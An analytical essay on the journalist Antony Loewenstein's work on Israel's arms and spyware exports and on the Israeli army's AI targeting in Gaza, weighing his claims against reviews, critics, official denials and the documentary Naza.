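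Israeli courts have not made the export system more transparent. In 2016 the human rights lawyer Eitay Mack and the politician Tamar Zandberg asked Israel's High Court to suspend NSO's export licence. The government demanded a closed hearing, and the court did not release its ruling. Esther Hayut, the president of the Supreme Court, said that the economy "rests not a little on that export". The rules have since loosened. Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Advances Major Reform to Boost Defense Exports* (2025) announced a single licensing stage for most unclassified products and a longer list of countries where companies can market their products without a licence.

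Loewenstein's main modern example of arms diplomacy is the Abraham Accords, the 2020 agreements that opened formal relations between Israel and several Arab states. He argues that Benjamin Netanyahu, then prime minister, used spyware such as Pegasus to win over Gulf governments beforehand. The ministry's control over licences gave him the means to do so. But Israel and the Gulf states also shared a fear of Iran, which Loewenstein gave in a 2019 essay as a reason for Israel's cooperation with Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia also bought Pegasus but did not sign in 2020. Diplomacy also encouraged trade. In *Israel Sets New Record in Defense Exports*, the Israel Ministry of Defense's account of the 2022 figures, Kulas said that the accords were creating demand for Israeli systems.

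The older history gives better evidence that Israel sold arms to gain allies. *The close, secret ties that bound Israel to apartheid South Africa* (Loewenstein, 2024), an extract from the book, describes a security agreement of April 1975 that both governments promised to keep secret. Alon Liel, who later ran the Israeli foreign ministry's South Africa desk, said that Israel usually "gave the know-how and they gave the money". Israel went on selling despite a United Nations arms embargo. A senior foreign ministry official wrote in a 1984 telegram that the policy was never to admit such sales, even to a friendly American congressman. Alsheh's scholarly article *Dirty scapegoats* notes that Netanyahu denounced apartheid at the United Nations in 1986, when Israel had already been exporting arms and anti-riot tactics to South Africa.

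Israel supplied arms to Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship in Chile after the US Congress imposed an arms embargo on it. The Morning Star's review of the book says that CIA and State Department memos show this. Loewenstein has also said that Israel was at times a much bigger supporter of Pinochet than the United States was, but supplying arms after the embargo does not establish that.

These cases are stronger evidence about Israel's choice of customers than about any laboratory. Pinochet needed arms that Washington would not sell him, wherever they had been tested. Machold gave two similar examples from Central America, where Israel sent the Contra rebels in Nicaragua rifles captured from the Palestine Liberation Organisation in Lebanon and sold Arava aircraft that its own military did not want. In his view, Israel's real advantage was its willingness to sell to almost anyone.

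Zonszein found the historical survey impressive but at times simplistic, and wrote that calling Israeli foreign policy "amoral and opportunistic" hardly distinguishes it from any other country's. Loewenstein accepts that closing NSO would not end the demand for tools like Pegasus. In 2025, he said that Israel, unlike Italy, sees its arms industry as key to its long-term economic survival. That is a good reason to write a book about Israel's arms trade, but it doesn't make the trade worse than other countries'.

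### Whether the tools work

Pegasus does break into phones, and Mexican officials said it played a key role in the 2016 arrest of Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, the head of the Sinaloa drug cartel. The government had promised to use it only against serious criminals, but it spied on campaigners for a tax on sugary drinks. Officials also passed intercepted information and the spyware itself to the cartels, and killings of reporters rose sharply.

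The 2019 essay opens with the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Edward Snowden, the former American intelligence contractor, had said that Saudi Arabia used Pegasus on the phone of one of Khashoggi's contacts to follow what Khashoggi was doing. Elder of Ziyon replied to the essay that spyware was unlikely to have caused his death, since he had walked into the Saudi consulate of his own accord, but this did not address the allegation that he was being tracked.

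Whether border equipment works depends on what the buyer wants it to do. The European Union's border agency, Frontex, flies two Israeli drones, the Heron and Elbit Systems' Hermes. The Heron, which Israel tested over the occupied territories, can fly for 24 hours and carries thermal cameras, whose pictures operators in Warsaw watch live. It can find a sinking boat but cannot rescue anyone on it. One analyst said that this gives Frontex "the option to let refugees drown". Elbit also won a contract for surveillance towers on the US–Mexico border. The drones and towers probably detect people well enough, but equipment from a country with no occupation might do so too.

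On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led fighters broke through the Gaza fence, and the surveillance around Gaza, in Loewenstein's words, "all collapsed in a matter of minutes". He told Jewish Currents that the attack showed, in some ways, "the fallacy of the laboratory". Israel's arms exports still rose in 2023 and in each of the next two years. Either buyers were not relying on the fence's reputation, or such a reputation can survive much contrary evidence. Both explanations support Machold's view that "battle-tested" is partly hype.

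### Awards, podcast and film

Loewenstein's *The Palestine Laboratory* won the Walkley Book Award, one of Australia's main journalism prizes, on 23 November 2023. Books+Publishing's *The Palestine Laboratory wins 2023 Walkley Book Award* (2023) reported that it beat titles by Christine Kenneally and Nick McKenzie, in a year when several journalists boycotted the Walkleys over sponsorship by the fuel company Ampol. Remmerswaal's *Antony Loewenstein Has Won the 2023 Walkley Book Award* (2023) quoted the judges, who called the book "an exposé of the policies, weaponry, and technology" that Israel had used against Palestine and sold abroad. At the 2024 Victorian Premier's Literary Awards, it also won the People's Choice Award, which is decided by readers' votes, according to the book's publisher, Scribe.

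Loewenstein announced on his website that the book was one of six on the 2023 shortlist for the Moore Prize, a British-based award for human rights writing. The Christopher G. Moore Foundation's *Announcing the 2024 Moore Prize Jury for Writing on Human Rights* (2024) names the winner as Benjamin Black's *Belly Woman*, about Ebola. Scribe describes Loewenstein as a bestselling author, and Jewish Currents introduced the book as a "global bestseller", but neither gives sales figures.

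Loewenstein then turned the book into a four-part podcast with the American investigative outlet Drop Site News. The series began on 10 October 2024, according to Loewenstein's *The Palestine Laboratory podcast series*. According to Drop Site News' *The Palestine Laboratory Podcast*, the last episode covers events after the book, including Israel's use of AI-enabled weapons in Gaza, and features the Israeli journalist Gideon Levy and eyewitness accounts from Gaza.

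A two-part film for Al Jazeera English followed on 30 January 2025. According to Films For Action's *The Palestine Laboratory* (2025), Loewenstein talks to Israelis and Palestinians in the first part about how people and research move from the army into semi-private arms companies. He went abroad for the second part to look at the customers. Al Jazeera lists its subjects as Mexico's use of Israeli spyware, the monitoring of refugees and migrants in Greece and on the US–Mexico border, Israel's arms trade with India, and its secret alliance with apartheid South Africa.

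The Indian material complicates the argument most. Loewenstein visited India in 2024 and later said that Israeli companies had built many factories there, and that many of the drones Israel used in Gaza after October 2023 were from India. That makes India a supplier as well as a customer, so the trade doesn't only run outwards from Palestine. He also describes the relationship as ideological, based on mutual admiration between Netanyahu and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi. *Fabricating Homeland Security* (2024), Machold's book on the two countries, supports part of this. According to Hever's review, Machold found that India hired Israeli companies to train its security forces after attacks in Mumbai, and that Mumbai then adopted Israeli practices such as mass surveillance and preventive arrest.

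## Views on AI in war, and current work, 2023–2026

After the Hamas attack of October 2023, interviewers often asked Loewenstein about artificial intelligence, because the Israeli army was using it to find targets in Gaza. He answered mostly by extending the laboratory thesis, arguing that Israel and American technology companies are learning in Gaza what AI can do in war, and that other governments are watching.

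Loewenstein comments on the army's AI but did not break the story. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from the Guardian and from Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist who reported on it for +972 Magazine. Abraham and Rachel Szor then directed *Naza* (2026), an 80-minute documentary. The Venice film festival's entry lists it as a Guardian co-production (La Biennale di Venezia, *Naza*, 2026). According to Kampmark's *The language of extermination* (2026), the directors interviewed 24 military and intelligence personnel on Tel Aviv rooftops at night and disguised the interviewees' faces and voices.

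### How Lavender works

An AI targeting system is software that sorts surveillance data to propose people or buildings for attack. The best-known one, Lavender, proposes people. Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, explain the steps in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org. The army collects data on everyone in Gaza, including phone locations, communications, payments, drone footage and family ties. The software starts with a few confirmed militants and measures how closely everyone else's data resembles theirs. Each person gets a score from 1 to 100, and everyone above a chosen threshold becomes a target. A human then approves each strike, sometimes within seconds (Ben Daniel, *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, 2026). Planners also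 estimate how many civilians a strike will kill, which the army calls "naza", from the Hebrew for collateral damage, and commanders decide how many deaths to accept. Mottram's *NAZA review* (2026) reports that one interviewee in the film said a command had accepted up to 500 for a single target.

Lowering the threshold makes the list longer without adding evidence against the people on it. The film also gives an error rate of 15 per cent for one AI system, which tracked Hamas operatives to their homes. At that rate, a list of 20,000 people would include 3,000 people by mistake, not counting the relatives and neighbours who die in a strike on a home.

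The Israeli military disputes this account. In April 2024 it told the Guardian that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kampmark noted that the military answered *Naza* in a 10-page document, accusing the filmmakers of presenting a "distorted, misleading and disingenuous picture" of how it plans strikes. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called the film "a false, misleading, and biased narrative".

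How analysts used Lavender's scores matters more than whether it counts as a database. A high score was only a lead if they investigated every name, but it more or less decided who would die if they approved names in seconds. The insiders who spoke to Abraham describe something much closer to approval in seconds, and there are enough of them to take seriously. But Mottram, who admired the film, pointed out that viewers cannot check who the interviewees are.

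The many publications on Lavender also make the evidence look more independent than it is. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) says that the army "reportedly" uses AI to help decide whom to attack and when. Rehak likewise credits journalists for what is known about the data. Both therefore rely on press reports, which in Lavender's case come largely from Abraham and the Guardian.

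### Whether AI makes war more humane

Loewenstein made his best-known remark on the subject in an interview with Al Jazeera after the October attack, and he reposted the interview on his website. He said that people who promote AI in warfare expect it to make targeting more precise and kill fewer civilians, and in *AI-warfare isn't saving civilian lives* he answers, "I've seen literally no evidence for that."

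Lavender did not take angry people out of the Israeli targeting process, because people still chose the threshold and the number of civilians they were willing to kill. An interviewee from inside the Israeli system in *Naza*, quoted in Screen Daily's review, thought it better to leave identifying targets to AI than to "someone whose friend was killed by Hamas". This is one of the better arguments for AI, since software applies the same test to everybody, while an analyst in mourning might want revenge and see a militant in any young man. But another interviewee recalled the mood in the intelligence services as "we need to erase Gaza", and a third described the goal as "quantity, not quality".

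The Jewish Star's *'NAZA' accidentally makes the case for Israel* (2026) defends Israel on legal grounds, arguing that the film undermines its own claim that Israel operates outside international law. An army that estimates civilian deaths before a strike is at least making the kind of calculation that the law of proportionality requires, but if it then accepts 500 deaths to kill one man, it ignores the purpose of that calculation. Woodcock and Rehak go further and argue that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law.

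Ben Daniel distinguishes between accuracy and restraint. A more accurate weapon may kill fewer bystanders per strike, but it makes each strike easier to justify, so there are more strikes. He says this had already happened with Israeli bombs, which killed more bystanders in total as they became more accurate. Lawyers judge each attack separately under the laws of war, so an army could get legal approval for thousands of strikes that together destroy a city.

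It is harder to judge how much AI added to the destruction of Gaza. In his debate with Loewenstein for Jewish Currents, Machold said that AI was not really the story of the genocide. He saw carpet bombing in the pictures from Gaza and thought the outcome would have been the same with or without an algorithm. He suspected that the Israeli state would much rather have people discuss AI than the killing. But Ben Daniel says that killing on this scale would have been impossible without AI.

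His opening anecdote supports both of them. Two days into the war, Herzi Halevi, then the army's chief of staff, reported 1,500 air strikes to the cabinet, and Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000. Halevi said the army did not have that many approved targets. Netanyahu answered, "I don't care about targets", and told him to bring down buildings. Given that attitude, Netanyahu might have flattened Gaza without any software. But the army evidently did care about having approved targets, and by the 35th day it said it had attacked 15,000. That was more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014, and nearly three times the daily rate or more. AI probably mattered most in letting the army bomb at that rate while following a procedure that officers could sign off.

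By June 2026 Loewenstein was making a stronger claim. According to the notes for his episode of Dunn's *Computer Says Maybe*, a podcast about technology and politics, he believes precision warfare is "just performative" for Israel. He argues that Israel can kill precisely, but that precision conflicts with the logic of a genocide. He had already told Jewish Currents that in Gaza "mass destruction is the point".

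If he is right about that, Gaza is a poor test of the argument that AI can make war more humane. The conduct of an army that set out to destroy could not show how the same software would work under a high threshold and a low limit on civilian deaths. Loewenstein can fairly say that nobody should cite Gaza as proof that AI spares civilians. His stronger claim, that AI does "the opposite" of protecting them, fits Gaza well, but Gaza does not show that it holds for every army. A fair test would compare strikes planned with and without the software under the same rules.

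### Whether civilian deaths help sales

In the same Al Jazeera interview, Loewenstein said that the civilian toll in Gaza had not stopped the technology from selling and "will be seen as a bonus". He argued that other governments want to learn how to get away with killing on that scale.

The first half of the claim is well supported, since Israeli arms exports grew in every year of the war. In a 2025 column for Middle East Eye, a London-based news site, Loewenstein gave the example of Germany, which agreed to buy a missile defence system from Elbit for $260 million while Gaza was starving. But that purchase doesn't support the second half, because a government attracted by civilian deaths would be unlikely to start by buying missile defence.

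He also told Jewish Currents that many Western countries had sent missions to Israel in November 2025 to learn what it had done "well" and "not well" in Gaza. Armies routinely study other countries' wars, including wars they would never want to fight in the same way. To show that the deaths are a selling point, he would need evidence that buyers treat them as one. In a 2026 column on the American and Israeli war on Iran, he wrote that the Israeli weapons industry was "licking its lips" at the prospect of sales to the Gulf states, many of which the war had hit directly. This suggests a simpler explanation for demand, since countries under attack usually buy weapons.

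In September 2026, in his column on *Naza*, Loewenstein predicted that Israel would inevitably sell its AI targeting tools to countries that want to imitate what it did in Gaza, with help from Palantir, Amazon and Google. The Turkish site Haksöz Haber published a translation, *Seçimler yaklaşırken, NAZA tartışması İsrail krizinin tam kalbine isabet ediyor*. "Inevitably" is too strong. As Rehak explained, Lavender works because Israel controls Gaza and can gather data on almost everyone there. A buyer could get the software without comparable data. The exceptions would be governments that already watch a minority very closely, and those are the buyers Loewenstein worries about most.

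### The technology companies

Loewenstein's criticism of American technology companies has two parts, one about money and the other about ideology, and they don't fit together perfectly.

He told Jewish Currents that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for armies, had been "essential" in providing cloud services to Israel, but added that it was hard to say whether Israel could have managed without them. Israel is a small country, so its contracts are not worth much to companies of that size. They gain a demonstration for bigger customers, and most of the companies, he said, see no downside. Machold agreed that the companies were harvesting enormous amounts of data from the war. The notes to an earlier interview, Hassan's *Silicon Valley, Israel and the new AI arms race*, describe Microsoft and Amazon competing for defence contracts worth tens of billions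 of dollars.

This part of the argument improves on the book in one respect. Machold had complained that talk of an Israeli laboratory hides how much Israel depends on the West. If American companies are running their own tests in Gaza, the laboratory is partly American, and the complaint is weaker. But we then learn less from the thesis about Israel in particular.

The argument about ideology is more recent. According to the notes to Dunn's podcast, Israel and the United States don't need to take control of their technology industries because the companies already share their governments' aims. Loewenstein was blunter in remarks to the Spanish newspaper El Periódico, which he quotes on his website. He told the paper that Palantir's view of war is "a techno-fascist vision" that is spreading in Silicon Valley, and that leaders there see Western supremacy as the only way forward. He is also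 scornful of the idea that American and Israeli AI is ethical while Chinese AI is authoritarian.

The difference matters because a company that works for armies to make money may stop if it starts losing customers or staff, while one that believes in the cause will probably carry on. Palantir may well be the second kind, but Google, which once had "Don't Be Evil" as a motto, looks more like a company that took the work for the money. Companies also don't always agree with their governments. The reading list for another episode of Dunn's series includes an Axios report from February 2026 about a feud between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over the use of its model Claude in the Maduro raid. One quarrel doesn't show that the industry is independent, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments never need to pressure these companies.

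When Iran struck Amazon data centres during the war against it, Loewenstein told The Markaz Review that this "shows the modern face of war". The remark fits his wider point that if armies run on commercial cloud services, an enemy has a reason to treat the data centres as military targets, whatever else they store.

Loewenstein's work on AI focuses on its use in war and surveillance, who exports it, and the responsibility of the companies that supply it. At the 2024 Sydney Writers' Festival, he appeared with the AI researcher Toby Walsh in a session the festival advertised as being about technology, conflict, occupation and surveillance. In a virtual lecture to an AI conference in Helsinki, he spoke about the ideology behind AI warfare, which he thinks people too often ignore. The recent posts under the "AI" tag on his website all concern war, surveillance or technology companies. None is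 about the fear that people could lose control of advanced AI, though he may have discussed it elsewhere.

### The column on Naza

Loewenstein writes a monthly column for Middle East Eye. His column on the film *Naza* is more about how Israelis reacted to it than about AI. The film came out during an election campaign and had won the Special Jury Prize at Venice in September 2026. In the column's opening, which he reproduces on his website, Loewenstein writes that "almost the entire political establishment" competed to defame, shame and threaten the filmmakers.

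The Israeli army's chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, responded to the film by vowing to use "every tool at our disposal", and a minister accused the filmmakers of treason. Perry (2026), in *NAZA exposes Israel's crisis of credibility over Gaza*, an opinion article for the American Jewish newspaper The Forward, also described fury in Israel and said the film had reopened questions about AI-enabled decisions to strike. Middle East Monitor's *Israeli army attacks NAZA film, distances itself from Gaza crimes* (2026) reported that the army was still attacking the film at the start of October.

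Loewenstein goes further, arguing that the film exposes dark truths about mainstream Israeli society, from the far right to a centre and left that he calls supposedly enlightened. Some of the film supports him. One interviewee told the directors that most of his colleagues were left-wing and that there weren't really any "Arab haters" in his unit, which makes what the unit did more disturbing. But both directors are Israelis, as are the people who risked prison to talk to them, and the Israeli newspaper Haaretz interviewed Loewenstein about the film. He can fairly describe the political establishment this way, but extending the description to a whole society repeats a habit that critics noticed in his writing on the Ashrawi affair in 2003.

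He also points out in the column that Palestinian journalists in Gaza had already documented the destruction extensively, and that the Israeli army killed them in unprecedented numbers. Their reporting got less attention than the Israeli soldiers on a rooftop did. The excitement over *Naza* tends to obscure this.

### Other columns, films and the next book

In another column, Loewenstein called for a "moral reckoning" among Jews worldwide over Gaza, including what he called "AI- and cloud-enabled killing". After the antisemitic attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, he accused the Israeli government of pushing lies and racism on a grieving country within hours. When the Adelaide Festival told the Palestinian author Randa Abdel-Fattah the following month that her appearance at its writers' week would be "culturally insensitive", he wrote a column about that too.

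In late 2025 he began *The Antony Loewenstein Podcast*, a weekly programme on politics. Many episodes are interviews with authors. Recent guests include the journalist Akbar Shahid Ahmed, who wrote a book about the Biden administration and Gaza, and Bushra Othman, a doctor who edited a collection by Australian and New Zealand medics who had worked there. He also gives many interviews. In 2026 he talked to Serbian television about Serbia's growing ties with Israel, and to a festival audience in Krakow about *The Palestine Laboratory*, which is now out in Polish. His readers help fund his work.

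*Germany's Israel Obsession* (2025), which Loewenstein made with Black Leaf Films for Al Jazeera English, is about Germany, where he is a citizen. Germany and Israel have supplied each other with arms for decades. Loewenstein told Jewish Currents that Israel was selling weapons to Germany by the late 1950s, which was controversial so soon after the Holocaust, and that Germany and the United States have been Israel's two largest arms suppliers since October 2023. German governments have long explained their support for Israel by Germany's responsibility for the Holocaust. That explains the policy better than "obsession" does, but it doesn't settle how far that responsibility should extend to arming a war in Gaza.

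In 2024 the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, showed *Not In My Name*, a documentary about Loewenstein. He is now writing an investigative book on Israel and Palestine, which he plans to publish in late 2027. The Neilma Sidney Literary Travel Fund and the Walkley Foundation helped pay for his research trip there.
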